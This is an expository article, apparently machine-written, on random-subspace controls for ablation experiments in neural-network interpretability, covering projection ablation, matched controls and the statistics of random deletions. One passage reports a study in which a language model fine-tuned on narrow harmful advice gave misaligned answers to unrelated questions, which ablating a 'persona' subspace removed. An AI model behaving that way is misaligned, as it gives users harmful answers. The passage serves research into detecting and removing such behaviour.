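# Random-subspace controls for ablations of neural network representations

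## What an ablation removes and why it needs a control

A random-subspace control is a baseline for ablation experiments on neural networks. In an ablation experiment, a researcher deletes part of a network's internal state while the network runs and measures how much its performance drops. The control repeats the deletion on a randomly chosen part of the same size. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, need this baseline because almost any deletion can do some harm. A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how far accuracy would have fallen after a random deletion.

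### Activations, directions and subspaces

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list at one layer for one input position, such as one word of a sentence, is called an activation, and its length is the layer's width, d. Small research models may have a width of 128, while Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, has a width of 4,096. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the layers share one running activation vector called the residual stream. The layers are made up of attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, and every block adds its output to the stream (*Off-Axis, On Purpose*, 2026).

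A list of d numbers is also an arrow in d-dimensional space. A concept may not line up with any single coordinate, so researchers look for it along directions, which are arrows of length one that can point anywhere. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends in that direction. A set of k mutually perpendicular directions spans a subspace of rank k.

Most candidate directions come from a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun. The candidate directions are the classifier's one or more weight vectors. A probe that scores well shows that the property can be predicted from the activations at that layer, but not whether the network uses it.

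### Deleting a subspace

Projection ablation deletes a subspace from an activation h by subtracting the part of h that lies inside it:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Multiplying h by Qᵀ gives k numbers, the component of h along each column. Multiplying those numbers by Q gives the part of h inside the subspace, and the subtraction removes that part.

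Take h = (5, 5, 1) and let Q have the single column q = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose length is one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The extent of h along q is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. The ablation subtracts 7q = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from h and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 1), whose extent along q is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The deletion has rank one, but it changes two coordinates because q has nonzero entries in both. The squared length of h was 51, of which the ablation removed 49. The average of this removed squared length over many inputs is the removed energy of the ablation.

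*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) points out that an orthogonal projection moves each vector to the closest point that has no component in the deleted subspace. In that geometric sense, it is the mildest way to empty the subspace. Other ablations replace the component with an average or a borrowed value instead of zero. A probe's raw weight vectors are seldom perpendicular or of length one, but they still define an orthogonal projection. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026), a study of robot-control models, computes the part to remove from a vector h as Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wh, where W is a probe's four-row weight matrix.

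### From damage to use

An ablation tests whether a network uses a property that can be read from its representations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) describe two inferences, each of which has a weakness. If a network uses a property for a task, removing the property should hurt its performance on that task. If removal does little or no harm, the property is not an important part of how the network solves the task.

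An ablation can leave accuracy unchanged even when the network uses the targeted information, because the deletion may not have removed all of it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates. Suppose the activation stores a binary value y twice, h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate makes that probe fail, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate without loss. If the network reads the second copy, its accuracy stays the same, however much the task depends on y. In the small sequence models Jiang tested, a probe refitted after a one-direction ablation recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

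Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, targets the remaining copies. It fits a probe, deletes the probe's directions, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network could still recover gender 85% of the time. INLP can take many rounds, and Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers for the language model BERT. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) argued that one well-chosen projection hides an attribute from linear classifiers about as well as INLP does and changes the remaining space less.

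That disturbance also weakens the other inference, that if an ablation lowers performance, the model was using what it removed. Elazar and colleagues warn that any modification of an activation may lower performance, whether or not it removes something the task needs. One reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Deleting a subspace to remove one feature then also removes parts of many others. Nadaf (2026) therefore argues in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that "no effect" is the wrong hypothesis to test against.

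A change can also do damage because of its size and location, whatever it removes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, show this for a coarser kind of ablation, replacing the whole output of one block in an image classifier with its average. For each block they also applied the same change with its coordinates shuffled, so that it had the same length and entered at the same place but no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest of three MambaVision models, over 50,000 images, the real ablations lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The difference between real and shuffled damage, pooled over blocks, lay between −0.044 and +0.016 points. Without the shuffled control, a reader would have taken the MambaVision losses for a measure of what each block contributes. But in another classifier, DeiT-Small,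 real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions did.

The hypothesis that an ablation has to defeat is therefore a comparison. Let D(S) be the loss in performance after deletion of subspace S, let T be the targeted subspace, and let R be a comparable subspace that the researcher chose without regard to the concept. The null hypothesis is that T does no more damage than R:

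D(T) ≤ D(R)

R is drawn at random, so D(R) has a distribution. One can compare D(T) with the mean of that distribution, the null baseline, or apply a stricter test and measure how often a random draw does at least as much damage as T. The two comparisons can disagree when D(R) varies widely, because D(T) can then exceed the mean even though many random draws do as much damage.

Nadaf fine-tuned a language model on harmful advice in a narrow domain, after which 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Deleting a "persona" subspace of rank at most 4 from three layers throughout the fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace of matched rank left it at 27.5%. Nadaf had chosen the random ablation's effect as a fraction of the targeted one's as the test statistic in advance. This ratio should be near one if the null hypothesis holds and near zero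 if the targeted subspace is special. It was 0.007.

When removing a random subspace does as much harm as removing the target subspace, Elazar and colleagues conclude only that there is no evidence the network uses the property. The network may still use it through directions that the ablation did not remove.

### Random baselines before ablation controls

Interpretability researchers faced the same problem before it arose for deleted subspaces. In 2017, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, as a test of whether an image classifier is sensitive to a concept such as stripes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the concept's direction. The TCAV score for the class "zebra" is the share of zebra images for which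 a small step along that direction raises the network's zebra score. Because a random collection of images also yields a direction and a score, they retrained each concept direction, typically 500 times, against different random images, and kept the concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5.

Later work used comparisons closer to a null distribution. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that even random vectors produce non-zero sensitivity. It replaces the original t-test, which underestimated how much null scores vary, with a comparison against directions fitted to shuffled concept labels. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses the mean score of directions trained on pairs of random image sets as the null for every other score.

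Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the corresponding control for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether a high probe score reflects the activations or merely the probe's capacity to memorise. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the hidden-layer probe 92.8%, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 points.

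Control tasks assume that activations cannot contain the answer to a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Activations encode which word they represent, so a probe can recover a random label assigned to that word. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

TCAV's random directions and the control tasks both use the same fitting procedure without the concept. With INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues also considered the number of directions removed. Their method might have beaten earlier ones simply because it deleted more, so they compared removing ten learned directions with removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "he" and "she". The accuracy of linear gender classification fell to 54.4% with the learned directions removed and to 80.7%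 with the hand-picked ones removed. Elazar and colleagues then replaced the hand-picked directions with random ones and measured the effect on the network's own predictions.

### What makes a control comparable

A control subspace can match the target in rank, in the energy it removes, or in the procedure that produced it. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026), a study of networks that predict the behaviour of simulated objects, uses random subspaces, random directions of matched length and shuffled labels side by side. Most studies use fewer kinds of control, and the choice can determine what they conclude.

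The simplest control is a random subspace with the same rank as the target. Nadaf built one by filling a matrix of the target's shape with random Gaussian numbers and making its columns perpendicular and of length one. The robot-control study drew ten such subspaces and averaged the results. If deleting the target does more damage than deleting these controls, that rules out one explanation for the harm, the number of deleted directions.

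Deleting a target direction may reduce accuracy more than deleting a random one simply because it removes more activation. In the three-dimensional example, deleting q removed 49 of the 51 units of squared length, whereas deleting a direction drawn uniformly at random would remove 17 on average, a third of the total. If the rest of the network lost accuracy in proportion to the squared length removed, regardless of direction, deleting q would reduce accuracy almost three times as much as its rank-matched controls would on average, even if q encoded no concept. A control that removes the same squared length as q, such as (0.8, 0.6, 0), would reduce accuracy by the same amount.

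This problem arises in practice because activations in trained networks can be concentrated in a few directions, a property called anisotropy. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a single coordinate held 59% of the variance of the residual stream in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.4% in OLMo-3, a model of similar size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while other models need hundreds. A uniformly random direction in a wide layer is nearly perpendicular to these few directions, so ablating it usually removes very little variance. Directions fitted to data tend to remove more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned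 direction held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance across five sets of activations, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%.

An energy-matched control removes this advantage. *DecodeShare* (2026) defines it as a control that the experimenter chooses or rescales until its expected squared perturbation equals the target's, so any remaining gap in damage must come from which directions were removed. Nadaf did not run one and acknowledges that the persona experiment therefore cannot separate "this direction in particular" from "a direction the model measurably uses". Jiang's control used random directions with variance within 20% of the probe's. Most of the probe directions in that study carried tens of times the energy of a random direction, but deleting the matched random directions never removed more than 0.004 of the accuracy above chance, so energy does not explain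 the damage that deleting some probe directions caused. Energy also matters when an ablation does no harm. One of Jiang's models had a probe direction with no more energy than a random one, so deleting it hardly changed the representation, and the near-zero damage was uninformative.

Matching can make a control too similar to the direction it is meant to test. The energy-matched control (0.8, 0.6, 0) has a cosine of 0.96 with q because most of h's length lies in that region. Reblitz-Richardson found the same problem in high dimensions, in a test of geometric alignment that drew random directions to follow the spread of the activations. The 95th percentile of the cosine between such directions was 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. The Qwen controls were nearly identical to one another, so they could not be used to distinguish a special direction from an ordinary one.

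For the third match, a researcher shuffles the concept labels, fits a direction exactly as before, and deletes or edits along it. This direction carries no information about the concept beyond chance, but it still comes from real activations. For example, if the fitting method takes the difference between two group means, shuffled groups give a direction that leans towards where the activations vary most, unlike a direction drawn uniformly at random.

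*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports a case in which this changed the conclusion. The experiments gave language models multiple-choice questions with a cue that named a wrong answer, then tested whether the models' later explanations used an internal trace of the cue. In one model, a fitted direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry in all three repetitions. By that standard, the direction was specific to the cue. But a direction from the same pipeline with scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect with an edit of comparable size, and Eftekharizadeh no longer counted the result as evidence that the explanation used the cue. Scrambled labels do not always produce such a large effect. In the states-of-mind study, deleting a direction fitted to permuted labels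 left a probe's predictions largely unchanged, while deleting the one fitted to the true labels made them collapse.

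## The mathematics of removing random directions

On average, a rank-matched control that ablates a random subspace of rank k removes the fraction k/d of an activation's squared length, which is why a random direction in the three-dimensional example removed a third. This average is the same for every activation, but single draws vary around it, sometimes by more than the average itself. A researcher can calculate the average and the variation before running the network.

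### The share that one draw removes

Let h be a d-dimensional activation, let P = QQᵀ be the projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace, and let s = |Ph|²/|h|² be the share of squared length that deleting that subspace removes. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives the intuition for the average of s. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of h along any d perpendicular directions add up to |h|². If the directions are random, each has the same expected share, 1/d, so k of them have an expected share of k/d.

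The full distribution of s follows from rotational symmetry. Rotating h and the subspace together does not change s. Holding h still and drawing the subspace at random therefore gives the same distribution as holding the subspace still and drawing the direction of h at random. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, make this swap and let the fixed subspace be the first k coordinates. To draw a random direction, they fill a vector with d independent standard Gaussian numbers z₁, …, z_d and divide it by its length. The share is then

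s = (z₁² + … + z_k²) / (z₁² + … + z_d²)

The numerator is a sum of k squared Gaussians, and the denominator adds d − k more that are independent of the first k. A ratio of this form has a Beta distribution, and Li (2026), in *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy*, uses the same argument to prove that

s ~ Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2)

The mean of this distribution is k/d, and its variance is 2k(d − k)/(d²(d + 2)). For a layer of width 768, the width of the smaller version of BERT, the formulas give these values:

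| Rank k | Mean share removed | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a percentage of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.18 points | 141% |
| 22 | 2.9% | 0.9 points | 30% |
| 264 | 34.4% | 2.4 points | 7% |

The last column falls because of concentration of measure, the tendency of a quantity that depends a little on each of many random numbers to stay close to its average. The relative standard deviation is √(2(d − k)/(k(d + 2))), or about √(2/k) when k is a small part of d. It therefore depends mainly on the number of directions removed, and widening the layer does not reduce it. When only one direction is removed, the standard deviation exceeds the mean in every layer wider than four dimensions. Half of all single random directions remove less than about 0.46 times the average share, and one in twenty removes more than 3.8 times the average. At width 768, reducing the standard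 deviation to a tenth of the mean requires removing 159 directions.

Dasgupta and Gupta's inequality also bounds the chance that a random subspace removes at least twice its average share. The bound is 3.4% at rank 22 and below one in 10¹⁷ at rank 264. At rank one it is 86%, which is too weak to be useful.

The fraction k/d is also the expected overlap between two unrelated subspaces, meaning the average share of one subspace's unit vectors that lies in the other. Before running any ablation, Nadaf compared the persona subspaces from four separate domains against this baseline. They had rank 4 in a layer of width 5,120, so chance overlap would be 4/5,120, or 0.00078, but the measured overlap averaged 0.513. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) express the same baseline as an angle in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. Pairs of random low-rank subspaces in about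 4,000 dimensions averaged 88.7° apart, almost perpendicular.

### Shrinkage and error

A deletion shortens the activation and also turns it. The removed part Ph is perpendicular to what remains, h − Ph, so the dot product of Ph with h equals |Ph|², which is s|h|². The component of Ph along h is therefore exactly sh. Call the rest of the removed part e. It is perpendicular to h, and the ablated activation is

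h′ = (1 − s)h − e, where |e|² = s(1 − s)|h|²

The first term is a shrunken copy of h, and the second is an error. Over many draws, the shrinkage averages k/d, and the squared length of the error averages about (k/d)(1 − k/d)|h|². The exact value is this times d/(d + 2), which is 0.997 at width 768. The subspace is random, so the error is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to h.

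The error is longer than the removed share s might suggest, because s is a share of squared length. Deleting 22 of 768 directions shortens h by 2.9% along its own direction and adds a perpendicular error about 17% as long as h. Deleting 264 shortens h by 34% along its own direction and adds a perpendicular error 47% as long as h. The angle between h and h′ has cosine √(1 − s), so the two deletions turn the activation by about 10° and 36°.

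The shrinkage may have no effect on a later layer, because most current transformers normalise the residual stream before each block. They often use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. *DyLLM* (2026) gives a short proof that this cancels the vector's overall scale. Multiplying a vector by a positive number α also multiplies its root mean square by α, so the division cancels α. Layer normalisation, the older method, first subtracts the mean of the entries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites it as that subtraction followed by RMSNorm. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so scale cancels there too.

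Normalisation cannot undo the error, because it multiplies (1 − s)h and e by the same number and so does not change the angle between h and h′. When (1 − s)h is scaled back to the length of h, the error becomes √(s/(1 − s)) times as long as h. This is about 17% of h's length for 22 deleted directions and 72% for 264.

The cancellation also applies only to a block's input. The residual stream stays short, and the block adds an output of ordinary size to it, so the output is larger relative to the stream's existing contents than it would have been without the deletion. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports a related effect in small trained models. A two-layer model made only of attention blocks with normalised inputs easily became insensitive to the scale of its input, except for the effect of a bias term in the input projection. In a full transformer, the residual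 stream also introduced scale dependence, which the model partly offset by producing attention outputs longer than the vectors already in the stream.

Deleting a subspace shrinks the activation, and whether that shrinkage reaches the next block depends on whether the deletion comes before or after normalisation. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing a concept from activations, erases the concept from each block's input immediately after normalisation, so the block receives the shrunken activation.

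### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

A well-known theorem seems to promise that random deletion does little harm. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that a set of points in a high-dimensional space can fit into far fewer dimensions with almost no change in the distances between them. In Dasgupta and Gupta's version, there are n points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and m is any whole number with

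m ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

Then some map into m dimensions multiplies the squared distance between every pair of points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

To prove it, Dasgupta and Gupta project the points onto a random m-dimensional subspace and multiply the result by √(d/m) to make up for the average loss of length. The difference between two points is itself a vector, so the share of it that the projection keeps follows the Beta law. Their inequality shows that a given pair falls outside the tolerance with probability at most 2/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair fails is at most 1 − 1/n.

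For 10,000 activations and a tolerance of 20%, ln n is 9.21 and the denominator is 0.01733, so the lemma requires an ablation to keep 2,126 dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a researcher could delete 1,970 random directions out of 4,096 and still meet this condition. A success probability of 1/n, here one in 10,000, is enough to prove that a suitable map exists, but it gives little assurance about the single subspace that an experimenter draws. By the same inequality, an ablation that keeps 2,657 dimensions succeeds in at least 99% of draws.

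The formula does not include the width d, so for narrow layers it can require more dimensions than exist. At width 768, it gives no guarantee for 10,000 points with an error tolerance of 20%, even though distances there are quite stable. Dasgupta and Gupta's proof uses a sharper inequality that does include d. When 264 of 768 directions are deleted, this inequality gives a probability of at least 80% that every squared distance among 10,000 points, after rescaling, is within 24% of its original value.

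Even so, the lemma does not bound the damage an ablation does to a network. It describes the surviving part of the activations after it has been rescaled by √(d/m), but a projection ablation leaves that part at its reduced length. Normalisation may rescale it, but only where blocks read the residual stream.

A layer computes dot products between the activation and its weight vectors, and the guarantee for dot products is weaker than the one for distances. In *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time*, Lim and Durrant (2017) prove that, under a related kind of random deletion, the dot product of two vectors may shift by up to ε times the product of their lengths. This shift can be much larger than the dot product itself. For example, if a weight vector and an activation both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.05, an ε of 0.2 allows any value from −0.15 to 0.25 after the deletion,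 so even the sign may change.

Lim and Durrant point out that the lemma is useful for methods whose output depends only on the geometry of the data, such as nearest-neighbour classification and k-means clustering. These methods run on the projected points and can adapt to them. A trained network instead applies weights it learned on complete activations, and the lemma does not cover how sensitive those weights are to an error. Estimating the loss requires an account, such as superposition, of what the network stores along its directions.

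### When activations vary unevenly

The Beta law describes one activation, but an experimenter deletes the same subspace from thousands of activations and averages over them. Across the whole set, the ablation removes a variance of Tr(PΣ), where Σ is the activations' covariance matrix and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Its mean over random subspaces is simple. Averaged over all draws, P cannot prefer any direction, so the average must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The trace of P is always k, so the multiple is k/d, a result that *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) also derives entry by entry. It follows that

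mean of Tr(PΣ) = (k/d) Tr(Σ)

The average fraction of variance that a random subspace removes is the same for every covariance matrix, even one with almost all its variance along one direction.

Anisotropy does change how much the draws differ. Ait Haddou (2026), in *Readout Orientation Controls Measurement-Accessible Quantum Tangent Geometry*, works out the exact variance for a problem in quantum computing that has the same mathematics. Let C be the covariance matrix divided by its trace, so that its eigenvalues are the shares of variance along the principal directions. The share of variance that a random subspace removes then has variance

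2k(d − k)(d·Tr(C²) − 1) / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

Tr(C²) is the sum of the squared shares. If the activations are isotropic, it equals 1/d and the expression is zero, so every random subspace of rank k removes exactly k/d of the variance. If all the variance lies along one direction, Tr(C²) equals 1 and the expression reduces to the variance of the Beta law. The spread is therefore largest for a single vector, and averaging over inputs reduces it only to the extent that the activations lie in different directions. Ait Haddou calls 1/Tr(C²) the effective dimension and shows that the relative standard deviation is at most √(2/(k × effective dimension)).

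The effective dimension of a language model's activations can be very small. In Qwen2.5-7B, the dominant coordinate has 59% of the variance. The square of that share is already 0.35, so the effective dimension is below 3 in a layer with thousands of coordinates. The variance removed by random subspaces of rank 22 would then have a standard deviation of at least 18% of its mean. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the dominant coordinate's share is 32%, the standard deviation would be at least 10% of the mean. For a single random direction in the Qwen layer, it would be at least 83%, so two such controls could easily remove very different amounts of variance.

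These formulas also apply to removed energy, which includes any constant offset in the activations, if the average of hhᵀ replaces the covariance matrix. The mean share removed is still k/d. The offset acts like one more direction with a large share of the energy. If the offset is large, removed energy can vary more between draws than removed variance does.

An average close to k/d is not evidence that activations are isotropic. In Ait Haddou's simulated quantum circuits, certain fixed subspaces retained close to the share of variation expected from their rank, even as the effective dimension fell from 75% of the full dimension in small circuits to 2.3% in larger ones. But in one type of 12-qubit circuit, a subspace fitted to the data retained 3.06% of the variation in held-out data, more than the 0.29% expected from its rank. A targeted subspace can likewise contain more energy than its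 rank-matched controls, which is the reason to match controls by energy.

When variance is uneven across directions, a random subspace may also not be unrelated to the target. Park and colleagues note that two subspaces can be almost perpendicular and still carry correlated signals when the residual stream is highly anisotropic. Both may have a small component along the same dominant direction, in which case deleting the random subspace removes some information that the target also carries.

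### Random coordinates and random directions

Some experimenters set k randomly chosen entries of a d-dimensional activation to zero. This is simpler than drawing a rotated subspace and removes the same average share of the squared norm, k/d, but the spread around that average can be very different.

Lim and Durrant give the extreme case of a vector with a single nonzero entry. Deleting randomly chosen coordinates removes the whole vector if they include that entry and nothing otherwise. Deleting 22 of 768 coordinates removes the whole vector in 2.9% of draws, so the standard deviation of the removed share is 16.7 points. For rotated directions, the standard deviation is 0.9 points for any vector.

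In general, let wᵢ be the share of |h|² held by coordinate i. The standard formula for sampling without replacement gives the variance of the removed share as

k(d − k)(Σwᵢ² − 1/d) / (d(d − 1))

If all entries of h have the same magnitude, deleting random coordinates gives zero variance and is more predictable than deleting random directions. The two methods have equal variance when Σwᵢ² is 3/(d + 2), which is about the value for a vector of independent Gaussian entries. A random rotation gives any vector roughly Gaussian entries, so the spread from deleting random directions does not depend on how h's squared length was distributed across its original coordinates. For an activation far from the Gaussian case, with 59% of its squared length in one coordinate, deleting 22 random coordinates out of 768 would remove a share with a standard deviation of at least 9.8 percentage points.

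Lim and Durrant therefore need a condition on the data to prove a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for coordinates. No entry's square may exceed c/d of the vector's squared length, where c is a constant between 1 and d. The number of coordinates to keep grows with c². For the natural photographs they tested, c ranged from 2.2 to 9.7. For the activation in the last example, c would be at least 0.59d, and the required number of coordinates would exceed the width.

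The two controls also differ in whether their results depend on the choice of coordinates. The architecture gives the coordinates of the residual stream no special role. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* explains that rotating the whole stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match, produces a model that computes the same function. Deleting uniformly random directions gives the same distribution of damage in both versions of the model. Deleting random coordinates may give different distributions, because the rotation can spread a dominant coordinate over hundreds of others. Random directions are therefore the closer match for a targeted subspace that came from a probe. Random coordinates suit a target that is itself a set of coordinates, such as a group of neurons inside a feed-forward block.

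### Deleting at every layer

A small deletion can become a large one when an experimenter repeats it. Suppose an early block writes a vector v to the residual stream, and the experimenter then deletes 2% of the stream's dimensions at each of 32 layers, drawing a new random subspace every time. The first deletion leaves 98% of the squared length of v on average. The second subspace is independent of the first, so it removes 2% of whatever remains, and so on. After 32 layers the expected remainder is

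0.98³² ≈ 0.52

If the experimenter instead draws one subspace and deletes it at all 32 layers, 98% remains. The first deletion leaves v with no component in that subspace, so the other 31 remove nothing more from it.

Independent deletions turn v by about 44°, while deleting one shared subspace turns it by about 8°. After independent deletions, v retains 52% of its original squared length. Its component along the original direction is also 52% of the original length, which accounts for 27% of the original squared length. The remaining 25 percentage points are error perpendicular to the original direction.

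Independent deletions also change the balance between layers. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) expresses the input to a model's final prediction as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks, which the model normalises as a whole. A vector added just before the last eight deletions keeps 85% of its squared length, compared with 52% for one added at the start. Normalisation multiplies the whole sum by one number, so it cannot restore the early contributions relative to the late ones. Under a shared subspace, every contribution added before the last deletion loses 2% of its squared length on average.

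These figures don't include any changes that the deletions cause in the outputs of later blocks. Those blocks take the altered stream as input, and their changed outputs may restore part of v or add further errors. The calculation gives the amount of v that the deletions remove, but the effect on performance has to be measured by experiment.

The compounding is much stronger at higher ranks. In a test on BERT, *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from a single layer. Removing twelve independent random subspaces of that rank, one at each layer of a 12-layer model of width 768, would leave 0.05% of an early vector's squared length. INLP subspaces are neither random nor independent, but *LEACE* also reports that applying INLP at multiple layers of a transformer turns its output into gibberish.

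A random control for a multi-layer ablation should therefore repeat its subspace across layers as the targeted ablation does. If the targeted ablation deletes the same subspace at every layer, a control that draws a new subspace at each layer removes much more of the early contributions than a shared control of the same rank. This could make a damaging targeted ablation seem no more harmful than a random one. The random control in *LEACE* uses a single subspace at all layers and draws a new one for each batch of text, so the average covers many subspaces. The erasure in *LEACE* changes the normalised input of each block without deleting anything from the stream itself, so the losses do not multiply along the stream as they do in the 32-layer example.

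Whether the random directions are drawn independently at each layer or reused makes little difference when the rank is very low. Nadaf's persona ablation removed at most four of 5,120 dimensions at each of three layers. Even with independent draws, the random control would remove only about 0.23% of the squared length of a vector written before the first of those layers.

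## Why a network's loss should rise as directions are removed

Geometry alone determines the average share of an activation that a random deletion removes, but the resulting rise in loss also depends on how later layers respond to what is left. For small deletions, a standard expansion gives the average rise. For larger deletions, there is only a conjecture, based on how features overlap in superposition, but experiments on how well networks tolerate disturbances suggest a curve of a different shape.

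### The cost of a small deletion

Hold the later layers fixed and treat the loss L as a function of the activation h at one layer. Let g be the gradient of L at h, which gives its slope in every direction, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which gives its curvature. A projection ablation changes h by −Ph, so to second order

L(h − Ph) − L(h) ≈ −gᵀPh + ½(Ph)ᵀH(Ph)

The average of P over random subspaces is k/d times the identity matrix. When k is much smaller than d, the average rise in loss is therefore

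average rise ≈ −(k/d) gᵀh + ½ · (Tr(H)/d) · (k/d)|h|²

The first term is the effect of shrinking h slightly. The second term is half the average curvature, Tr(H)/d, times the removed energy. Both are proportional to k, so deleting twice as many directions should double the increase in loss. The formula is accurate unless h itself points along one of the most sharply curved directions.

*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) applies the same expansion to dropout, which sets random coordinates of an activation to zero during training. Dropout also enlarges the remaining coordinates so that the average change is zero, which makes the gradient term vanish. Projection ablation does not rescale the activation, but multiplying the ablated activation by d/(d − k) would also make the average change zero. The gradient term also vanishes when the ablated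 activation is the model's last and is normalised with RMSNorm, because rescaling that activation does not change the output.

The average curvature should be positive in a model that predicts well. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* that the curvature matrix is the sum of two parts. One part combines the sensitivity of the output scores to the activation with the uncertainty of the prediction, and is never negative in any direction. The other part has a bound that shrinks with the square root of the loss. When the loss is low, the first part dominates, so random deletion raises the loss on average.

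Mudarisov and colleagues also tested the expansion by adding small random perturbations to the activations of trained language models. They measured the damage with cross-entropy and KL divergence. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient term alone predicted changes in cross-entropy about as well as both terms together. KL divergence measures how far the new predictions are from the original ones. It is at its minimum of zero when there is no perturbation, so it has no gradient term. The curvature term predicted it well at moderate perturbation sizes.

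The gradient term can have either sign, so a single random deletion may lower the cross-entropy on a particular input. Over many inputs, these increases and decreases tend to cancel. If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the next token in every context, they would cancel exactly, and the average rise in cross-entropy would equal the average KL divergence. Curvature would then determine the average rise from a small random deletion, even though the gradient dominates on individual inputs.

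The loss's curvature is concentrated in few directions. At almost every layer, Mudarisov and colleagues found that perturbations in sensitive directions did orders of magnitude more harm than equally long perturbations in insensitive ones. The effective number of sensitive directions, r, was far below the width. If the curvature were spread equally over 10 of 4,096 directions, a perturbation within those 10 would do about 400 times the damage of a random one of the same length. Concentration doesn't change the average damage from random deletion, but it makes the damage vary more between draws. For a single input, the standard deviation of the curvature term is about √(2/r) times its mean, or 45% when r is 10, even if every draw removes the same energy.

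The expansion fails when the slope and curvature at h no longer describe the loss at the ablated activation. Wei and colleagues warn of this for high dropout rates. It is also a serious concern for large deletions, because the error they add is not small compared with h. The expansion also requires a smooth measure of damage. Accuracy is not smooth, because an answer stays correct until another one scores higher.

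### Interference between overlapping features

Superposition gives a way to estimate the damage from larger deletions. Suppose a layer stores many features along random unit vectors f₁, f₂, and so on, and the activation is their sum weighted by their strengths a₁, a₂, and so on. A later layer reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with fᵢ:

fᵢᵀh = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ fᵢᵀfⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

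The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference, or cross-talk, from other active features. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 1/d, so with one other active feature of equal strength, the squared signal is about d times the mean squared interference.

Now delete a random subspace of rank k and leave the reading vector unchanged. The signal keeps a fraction of about (d − k)/d, so its square keeps (d − k)²/d². The mean squared interference falls from 1/d to (d − k)/d². The new ratio is

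[(d − k)²/d²] / [(d − k)/d²] = d − k

Deleting k of the d directions reduces both the squared signal and the interference, but it reduces the squared signal more. The remaining parts of the feature vectors, once rescaled, are random unit vectors in d − k dimensions, so the later layer receives the same interference relative to signal as it would from a layer of width d − k.

With m other active features of equal strength, removing k of the d directions lowers the ratio of signal power to interference power from d/m to (d − k)/m. For 50 such features at width 4,096, the typical interference is 11% of the signal. Removing a quarter of the directions raises it to only 13%.

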